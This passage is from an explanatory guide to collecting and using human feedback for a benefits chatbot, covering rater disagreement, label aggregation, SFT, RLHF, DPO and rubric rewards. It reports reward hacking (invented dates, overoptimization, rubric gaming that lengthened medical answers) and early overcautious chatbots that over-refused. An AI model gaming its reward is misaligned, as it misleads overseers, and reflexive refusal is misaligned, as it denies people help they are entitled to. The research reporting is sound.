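| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
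| Measurement artefact | The rater is confused or inattentive, or the task is faulty | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

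The distinction affects how a developer should respond to disagreement. Collecting more opinions or building a model for each group makes sense if people have different preferences. If they have no preferences, these methods only reproduce random answers more faithfully.

### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. One of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The researchers wanted participants' own opinions, particularly on values and controversial subjects, so they gave no guideline on what made an answer good.

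Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, by asking 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs count as similar, and it rises to 55% in an appendix analysis of 43,933 pairs.

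One objection is that similar prompts may deserve different scores, and it is a strong one for PRISM. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 of those pairs also had identical answers. The other 70 had different answers to the same prompt, and a rater could reasonably prefer one to the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference. But the same answer can deserve a different score in a different conversation. PRISM's raters also saw up to four answers together, so a plain greeting might have seemed better beside a clumsy one than beside a witty one. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so their counts don't show how common each type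 is among all ratings. They also considered whether a stable preference was plausible when they classified each case, so it is unsurprising that they classified every greeting as a non-attitude.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, and all 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged only three of these pairs equivalent. In one of the others, both prompts asked which objects people use to injure themselves, but one added that the user wanted to avoid the risks, so a careful rater could well consider it less harmful.

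After allowing for such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues found fewer serious contradictions:

- On the three equivalent pairs, people's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12%.
- On the other four pairs, people rated the apparently milder prompt as more harmful, by more than 15 points, in 8% of cases.

Together these serious contradictions make up 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 12%, a third of the original figure. It is also debatable whether some of the paired prompts are equivalent. Two asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but one mentioned ignoring alarms and raising reactivity rapidly, while the other mentioned maximising power. People rated the first 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have thought it more dangerous, but that does little to justify the scores of 100 and 0 that one person gave the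 two prompts.

The objection therefore weakens the estimates of how often people contradict themselves, but they clearly do. The agency can avoid most of the objection by showing a rater exactly the same answer twice, in the same conversation and next to the same alternatives.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

The figures quoted earlier from this study, that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm and moved average ratings by 13 points, rest on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

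inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme ÷ average variance of the rater's scores in random groups of the same size

A value near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the less consistent raters would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

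To test the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure appears to add these two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters seems to have changed 17 verdicts, or 11%.

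This is still a substantial effect, but the measure may count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose a lenient rater gives 20 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods, while a strict rater gives both 95. The lenient rater's scores vary more within the theme, but both raters may be applying a clear standard. This could partly explain why "inconsistent" raters were more lenient.

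Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters produces a better reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the agency can't screen for it when hiring. It is safer to remove ratings only when exact repeats show they are unreliable, and to check whether this makes the remaining group stricter or more lenient.

### Safety ratings from many people

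Most projects have three to five people rate each item, which is too few to tell a rare opinion from a common one. Suppose 40% of the public would call an answer unsafe. A random group of five will have a majority for "unsafe" 32% of the time, so the verdict depends partly on who is picked. With 104 raters, that chance falls below 2%.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings on this larger scale. They had 123 people in the United States, of various ages and ethnic groups, rate the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings of each conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

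Agreement within groups differed by ethnicity, but the ranking depended on the statistic. Latino raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater agreement. White raters scored highest, and multiracial raters lowest, on the share of people who chose the most popular response. There were only 13 multiracial raters, so their result is particularly uncertain.

The raters' majority verdict also differed from that of the company's safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. These experts write the safety guidelines, so they may have noticed breaches of policy that other people missed or didn't mind.

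Not all of the disagreement in DICES is a difference of opinion. A conversation counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about possible problems. A rater who accidentally answered "yes" 2% of the time on each question would mark about 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences from mistakes and badly designed questions.

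PluriHarms offers better evidence that some differences are stable. Li and colleagues gave 100 of one person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict that person's ratings of 50 other prompts. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. A model couldn't learn a person's habits from ratings made at random. However, some of these habits may have more to do with how people use the scale than with their values, since one person may simply give higher numbers than another.

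Knowing which groups a person belongs to helps much less. Li and colleagues found that the content of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while people's backgrounds and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But these tendencies are too weak for the agency to assume that one member of a group would give the same ratings as the others.

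### When several answers are acceptable

Raters sometimes disagree only because they have to choose one answer. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that picking a single winner can discard other answers that people consider valid.

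They tested the idea with 20 Malaysians and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. At least two answers had majority support on 79% of the prompts. On 41%, two or more answers tied for the most support.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. People accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The reasons people wrote are therefore more informative. For example, on a prompt about whether a private company should use Malay, all three raters accepted an answer based on business practice. Two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and office norms, because it explained both sides.

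Chua and colleagues make clear that the study is too small to describe Malaysian opinion, but its method is useful. The agency could ask raters whether each answer is acceptable before asking which they prefer, to find out whether the losing answer was wrong or only slightly less popular.

### Four ways to combine a 6–4 split

Developers usually have to turn several verdicts into something a model can learn from, and each method of doing this treats the ten verdicts on the answer about relatives differently.

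**Majority vote** records a pass. The label would be the same if all ten raters had passed the answer, so a model trained on it learns nothing about the four objections.

**Weighting by estimated accuracy** gives more influence to raters who seem more reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. It works like this:

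1. Use the votes to make a first guess at the correct verdict on every item.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with these guesses to estimate how often that rater wrongly passes or wrongly fails an answer.
3. Recalculate the probability of each verdict, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose passes and fails are equally common overall, and all ten raters are right 80% of the time. The probability that the correct verdict is "pass" is then

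0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ / (0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴) = 0.94

But if the six who passed the answer are right only 60% of the time and the four who failed it are right 90% of the time, the probability that the answer should pass drops to 0.002, so the minority is much more likely to be right.

This method is useful when raters disagree about a deadline, because there is a correct answer and some people know it. It assumes that every item has one true label and that raters make errors independently, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. On a question of values, it turns a 60% majority into 94% confidence in a true label that may not exist. If the same four raters object whenever an answer mentions relatives, the method can count their objections as errors and give their labels less weight on everything else. It would also give more weight to a majority who all made the same error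 because they used last year's leaflet.

**Keeping the whole distribution** records 60% pass and 40% fail. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls such vote shares naive soft labels. If p is the model's predicted probability of a pass, training typically tries to minimise

loss = −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

When the model is trained on the vote shares, the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so the model learns to predict the disagreement. Training on the majority label instead gives a loss of −ln(p), which pushes p towards 1. Vote shares don't show why the raters disagreed, though, and would also be 60–40 if four people had misread the answer.

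**Separate models for groups** preserve more of the pattern. Suppose all five raters who have never claimed benefits pass the answer, but only one of the five past claimants does. Separate models would predict pass rates of 100% and 20%. The agency could then see that past claimants, the people most likely to use the chatbot, dislike the suggestion. But five people are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for one pass out of five runs from about 1% to 72%.

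| Method | What it passes on to training |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass |
| Dawid and Skene, all raters equally accurate | 94% pass |
| Dawid and Skene, the four objectors much more accurate | 0.2% pass |
| Whole distribution | 60% pass |
| Separate models | 100% pass for people who haven't claimed, 20% for past claimants |

The chatbot still has to give the citizen one answer, whichever method the agency uses. Sometimes a different answer would satisfy nearly everyone. For example, if the agency offers emergency payments, the chatbot could mention those instead of relatives.

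### Effects on the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how these choices affect training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 AI answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each answer. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven models on different versions of the ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

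The raters' backgrounds had a small effect on the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 (about 3.5 percentage points) lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. These scores don't show that one group has better judgement, because GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness by its own standard. Conservative and Black raters had been more likely than liberal and white raters to see emotional awareness in the original answers.

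The way the researchers handled disagreement mattered more:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the size of the training sets may explain part of the result. With every rating kept, the models had 5,475 toxicity ratings to train on. Requiring full agreement probably left only about 260 answers, because raters disagreed by at least one point on roughly 85% of all answers.

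Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every one, although it also produced only one label per answer. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves some information about how strongly people felt. The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason to avoid majority votes on five-point scales, but little evidence that they must keep every individual rating to reduce toxicity.

Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

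### One policy or several?

A public agency has good reasons to apply one policy to everyone. Two citizens in the same situation must get the same answer about whether they qualify, and the chatbot can't tell one of them to declare cash earnings and the other not to. A single written policy also lets citizens challenge a wrong answer. Separate models for different groups would make this harder, and the agency would have to ask for personal details or guess them. It could also easily be wrong about what someone wants, since people in the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups they compared.

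A single policy may reflect only the views of the developers who choose it or of the largest group. Ali and colleagues make this criticism of training a model on principles fixed in advance. Average ratings can also hide a minority's objections. If 90 raters give an answer 5 out of 5 and 10 give it 1, the average is 4.6, the same as if 60 give it 5 and 40 give it 4. In the first case the answer may be insulting to a particular group, but the average wouldn't show that.

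Ratings from PRISM's participants suggest that a single standard is easiest to defend for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. Before their conversations with the models, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. These three averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely above and below that.

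The agency can therefore insist on one standard for eligibility rules, deadlines and fraud, and let citizens choose how much detail or reassurance they want. Someone with authority has to decide questions such as whether to mention relatives. That person should see the split between past claimants and everyone else, and the objectors' reasons, and should record why the agency overruled one side.

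## Turning judgements into changes in the model

Once the benefits agency knows which judgements to trust, it can use them to retrain the chatbot or rewrite its standing instructions. Retraining can change behaviour that instructions don't, but it requires specialist staff, access to the model and usually far more data.

| Route | Judgements needed | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | Answers that people wrote or edited | The model rarely produces a good answer, or keeps using the wrong format or tone |
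| Reward model and RLHF | Many comparisons, with new ones as the model changes | People can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | The same, but the developer wants simpler and cheaper training |
| Rubric rewards | Criteria for each prompt and a tested AI judge | Quality breaks down into points that a judge can check |
| New instructions | Comments that explain failures | The model can do the task once someone tells it what to do, or the team can't retrain it |

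### Fine-tuning on good answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict people's good answers word by word. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln(P₁) − ln(P₂) − … − ln(Pₙ)

Each P is the probability the model gave the next word of the human answer. Suppose a caseworker adds "Apply by 31 March" to an answer. If the model gave "Apply" a probability of 5% at that point, the word adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 60%, the word adds 0.5.

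A small set of good answers can be better than a large, uneven one. *Llama 2* reports that Meta got better results when it set aside millions of examples from other datasets and used fewer, higher-quality ones from its own suppliers. Meta stopped collecting them at 27,540. Answers from different suppliers led to markedly different models, so reading a sample before training is worthwhile. Meta's researchers also examined 180 of the human answers and found that the fine-tuned model often wrote equally good ones, so they moved their effort to collecting comparisons between answers.

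Liu and colleagues point out that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct version for the model to copy. The agency also shouldn't use this method to teach facts that change. A chatbot that has learned "31 March" from hundreds of examples may still give it next year, so the date belongs in the documents the chatbot consults.

### Reward models and RLHF

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score, r. They then train it on comparisons with a loss that comes from the Bradley-Terry model:

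loss = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose raters preferred an answer that gives the deadline to one that doesn't, but the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 and the second 1.0. The loss is 1.17. If training changes the scores to 1.5 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.26.

Meta also asked raters how much better the preferred answer was. When they said it was much better, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in scores. With a margin of 1, the second pair of scores would still have a loss of 0.60, so training would push them further apart.

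RLHF then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can change the model. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the new model writes. If the starting model gave an answer a probability of 1% and the new model gives it 20%, that answer contributes ln(20), or 3.0, to the average. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model. Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones.

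RLHF makes sense for a company with a steady supply of comparisons. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, and its reward models were still improving as it added more. Each PPO step on its largest model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took 18 to 37 hours.

Meta's first few versions used a simpler method, rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on those. This method can also damage skills that nobody is checking. The third version learned only from the second version's best answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and said this fixed the problem.

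### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can do without a reward model because of a mathematical property of the penalised objective. For a given reward r, the model that best satisfies the objective gives each answer this probability:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives r = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + β × ln(Z). Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves a loss that depends only on the chatbot's own probabilities:

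loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new / starting, better answer) − ln(new / starting, worse answer)])

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves the probability of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626.

The loss would fall by the same amount if the better answer became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. The chatbot would then more often write other answers, which raters may not have judged. So the agency has to read the new chatbot's answers rather than rely on the loss.

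DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF. Liu and colleagues think it is most attractive when the chatbot itself can represent people's preferences well. They favour a separate reward model when comparisons are scarce or DPO's assumptions may be wrong. A reward model can also score new answers that nobody has rated.

### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's early work shows how the choice of comparisons can cause problems in training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues collected two datasets. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse answer.

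Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, since a refusal is usually harmless but unhelpful. Training on both sets solved much of the problem, especially for larger models. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, reports that the chatbot trained on both sets was significantly more harmless than the one trained only on helpfulness.

But some early chatbots became overcautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A model can score well on harmlessness just by refusing, which is easy to learn. Anything better was hard to learn because the data contained few thoughtful responses to harmful requests. Crowdworkers had picked the worse answer at every turn, and the conversations had continued from there.

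Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved this. The researchers advised others to have people choose the best answer even in adversarial conversations.

Anthropic also collected new comparisons roughly every week for about five weeks, using its latest chatbots. It needed these because a reward model trained on mediocre answers has had little training in telling good ones apart. Even the final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons from the first stage but only 67% of those from the last.

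To test whether the new data helped, the researchers trained two chatbots on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000 each. One used only comparisons from the first stage, and the other used an even mix from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. The newer answers may not be the only reason, since Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project. The experiment shows the benefit only for helpfulness, because the weekly rounds collected no new harmlessness data.

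### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta dealt with the conflict by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each learned mostly from comparisons made for its own goal, with some of the other model's comparisons mixed in.

| Reward model | Correct on helpfulness comparisons | Correct on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

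Specialising made a large difference for helpfulness but only a small one for safety. The figures don't show how well one model trained equally on both would have done. Many of the mistakes behind the accuracy of around 64% were on near-ties. When raters had called one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons and the safety model on 94.3% of safety comparisons.

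During PPO, Meta used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as risky or the score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Suppose an answer about hiding income gets 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety. Its reward is 0.05 before rescaling. Averaging the two scores would give it 0.475, which a safe but mediocre answer might also get.

On Meta's test, 89% of the answers below the limit of 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all the unsafe answers fell below it. Tagging risky prompts in advance was therefore important. A benefits agency could likewise tag questions about undeclared income or other people's claims.

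### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only estimates what people would prefer, and it is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. Suppose the agency's raters preferred answers with dates, because most of the dates were correct. The reward model may learn to reward any date. The chatbot can then raise its score by adding dates to every answer, including invented ones, a problem known as reward hacking.

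*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the best-known study of the problem. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model for the imitations' scores, and measured the result with the gold model. The imitations' scores kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose in line with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

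These invented figures show the pattern:

| KL from the starting model | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A developer who saw only the learned score would keep training long after quality had peaked at a KL of 25. A real project has no gold model to show where the peak is, and a KL penalty doesn't show it either. DPO has the same problem, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites research that found the same rise and fall in methods without a reward model.

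Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the reward models to train the chatbot. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one, which suggested that the chatbot was exploiting that reward model's mistakes. This inexpensive check can't detect errors that both reward models share, such as an outdated deadline that every rater believed was current, so people still have to judge answers from several stages of training.

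### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can also use an AI judge's rubric score as the reward. Raters then don't have to compare new answers every time the model changes, and developers can see which criteria an answer earned points for.

But the sum can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the agency's rubric also gives 1 point each for a greeting, reassurance, an offer of more help and a link to the website. An answer with only the three essential facts (the eligibility rule, the deadline and where to apply) gets 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 points out of 15. An answer that omits the deadline but includes all four extras also gets 11. The extras are easier to learn, so the chatbot may learn to provide them and neglect the deadline.

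*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports this failure in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward that added up rubric points. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. This method is called group relative policy optimisation.

The researchers then scored the model in two ways. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resembled the training rubrics. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

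The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

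The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to mention an item from the rubric without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives points for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. If the agency put its three essential facts in one group and the four extras in another, the complete answer would still get 11 out of 15, while the answer without the deadline would get only 4.

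| Training reward for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric regained 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost. Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well in medicine, but much less well in science. Limiting the length of answers hardly helped, which suggests that the long answers were a symptom of the way the reward added up points.

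Fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection did better than any of these rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave a HealthBench score close to ProRubric's. But it lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 5 points, and a larger model's by 12. If the agency already has good example answers, it should try fine-tuning on them before building a rubric reward, and check how the model's other abilities change.

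### Gains from reusable criteria

Rubric rewards can also produce good results. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reduced thousands of HealthBench's criteria to 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical information. An AI model selects the relevant criteria for each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. The reward is the number of desirable criteria the answer meets minus the number of undesirable ones it meets, divided by the number selected.

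They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, and scored it with the physicians' original criteria:

| Reward used in training | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| One general criterion about following instructions | 0.278 |
| Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt | 0.321 |
| Health-SCORE | 0.345 |

The results were competitive with those from training on the physicians' criteria directly. Choosing relevant criteria was essential, since using all 29 for every prompt gave a score of only 0.051. Two experts checked the grouping of the criteria within several weeks, whereas HealthBench's physicians had needed 11 months. The time saved depends on having the physicians' work to start from.

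This is good evidence that reusable criteria can replace many individual rubrics, but weaker evidence that the answers are better for patients. The main test used the kind of score that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls coverage, which can rise while appropriateness falls. Two results are somewhat reassuring. Training with Health-SCORE shortened answers from 683 to 364 tokens on average, perhaps because one criterion penalises needless detail, and it gave the best results on a Chinese medical test with different criteria. But Yang and colleagues themselves warn that short answers don't rule out reward hacking.

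### Improving the instructions instead

Many organisations use a model they can't retrain, but they can still change its instructions. Yang and colleagues added the relevant Health-SCORE criteria to GPT-5's prompt. The model's score for taking account of the context rose from 0.23 to 0.50, and its accuracy score rose from 0.64 to 0.69.

An agency without a ready-made list of criteria can derive one from its raters' comments. Yuan, Cho and Weston (2024), in *System-Level Natural Language Feedback*, developed a method for this, which they presented at the language-technology conference EACL. They used comments that people had made while talking to BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that searches the internet:

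1. A program groups comments with similar meanings.
2. People read the groups, merge those that overlap, and write criteria for a good answer.
3. They add the criteria to a prompt and choose ways to measure each one.

About 15% of the comments on answers said the chatbot should use its search results, and another 16% pointed to a particular result that contained the answer. The first criterion was therefore to base answers on the search results. The others were to stay on the subject and sound confident.

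The researchers gave these criteria to GPT-3.5 and had it rewrite 1,000 answers that users had disliked. A model trained on users' ratings predicted that 77.0% of the rewrites would satisfy people, a modest gain over the 74.1% predicted when the prompt omitted the criteria. The criterion about confidence, which ruled out beginning with "I'm not sure", is risky because raters tend to miss mistakes in confident answers. The benefits agency should discourage needless hedging only when the chatbot has found the relevant rule.

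Yuan and colleagues also retrained BlenderBot 2 on rewritten answers, which a team without access to its model can't do. Their results are still a reason to keep the original comments. On one test, predicted satisfaction was 55.7% when the rewriting prompt contained only the general criteria, and 61.2% when it also included a person's comment on each answer. With comments from GPT-3.5 instead, it was 54.7%, apparently because those comments were vague, whereas people often named the missing fact.

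New instructions can fix one answer and spoil others. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Model Co-Evolution*, address this by turning each failure into a permanent test case. Their system has five steps:

1. An AI model suggests difficult prompts, and a person marks the chatbot's answers as good or bad.
2. The person explains what is wrong with a bad answer.
3. The system generates three similar prompts to check whether the explanation applies more widely.
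4. It suggests a change to the instructions, which the person can edit or reject.
5. It adds the failure and the similar prompts to the test set, then runs the old and new instructions on every case.

Lee and Kahng tested this with 12 people from South Korean universities, who wrote instructions for an AI model that moderates online comments. Each person spent up to ten minutes with the full system and up to ten with a plain editor, on different kinds of comments. They then labelled 20 new comments so the researchers could check how well the AI model followed each person's intentions.

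| Result | Plain editor | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test cases | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| People who put examples in their instructions | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Average length of instructions | 82 words | 112 words |
| Match with the person's own labels (F1, maximum 1) | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The improvement in the last row is promising but uncertain (p = 0.088). The system generated many of the cases in the larger test sets, so their size is less impressive than it looks, and some participants found its examples too similar. The plain editor offered no AI help, so the study can't separate the effect of the growing test set from that of the AI's suggestions. Still, four people using the plain editor finished with instructions that did not change the model's verdict on any of the 20 comments, which is a good reason to run saved cases after every edit.

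### One round with the benefits chatbot

Suppose the agency's raters write 120 comments on failed answers. Thirty of the comments are "omits the deadline" or similar, such as "doesn't say when to apply". The agency groups these together and has a caseworker look at the documents the chatbot had found for each answer.

In 24 cases, the deadline was in the documents but the chatbot left it out. In the other six, the chatbot's search didn't find the right page. Telling the chatbot to state the deadline could make it invent one in those six cases, so the developers also need to improve the search.

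The caseworker drafts the criterion "States the deadline when someone asks about a benefit." Before adopting it, the agency tests it on similar questions. An answer to "Can my sister still claim?" needs the deadline, but an answer to "I applied last week, when will I hear?" doesn't. The criterion becomes "States the deadline in the current rules when someone may still need to apply."

The developers then add this to the chatbot's instructions: "If the person may still need to apply, give the deadline from the rules you have found. If you can't find it, say so and give the agency's phone number." They also save the original failure as a test case:

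| Part of the test case | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "How do I claim housing benefit?" |
| Source | The current page of rules, with the deadline of 31 March |
| The answer must | Give that date and explain where to apply |
| The answer must not | Give another date or invent a requirement |
| Reason | A citizen who follows the answer could otherwise apply too late |

Staff record the source so that they know to update the test when the deadline changes. The agency saves the two similar questions too, then runs the chatbot on the whole test set with the old instructions and with the new ones. Suppose that with the new instructions the chatbot gives the deadline for housing benefit, but tells someone asking about a benefit with no deadline that it couldn't find the date. The developers add "If the rules say there is no deadline, tell the person that" to the instructions and run every case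 again.

If the chatbot still omits deadlines after several such changes, the agency may have to retrain it or ask its supplier to. The caseworker's corrected answers can serve as examples for fine-tuning. The agency can also pair each corrected answer with the original and use these comparisons for DPO or to train a reward model, though 30 would be far too few to train one from scratch.

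## Testing whether the revised model is better

The agency can run its saved test cases to check whether the chatbot repeats mistakes that caseworkers have already found. It can't use them to measure how much the chatbot has improved, because the developers kept rewriting the instructions until the chatbot passed those cases. To measure improvement, the agency has to compare the old and new chatbots on questions that the developers didn't use when making the changes.

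### Designing a fair comparison

The agency could draw the questions at random from those that citizens asked after the developers finished their work, leaving out any that closely match a saved case. The raters should be new too. If ten caseworkers supplied the comparisons used in training, the chatbot may have learned their tastes, such as a liking for bullet points, and the same ten people would score its answers higher for matching those tastes.

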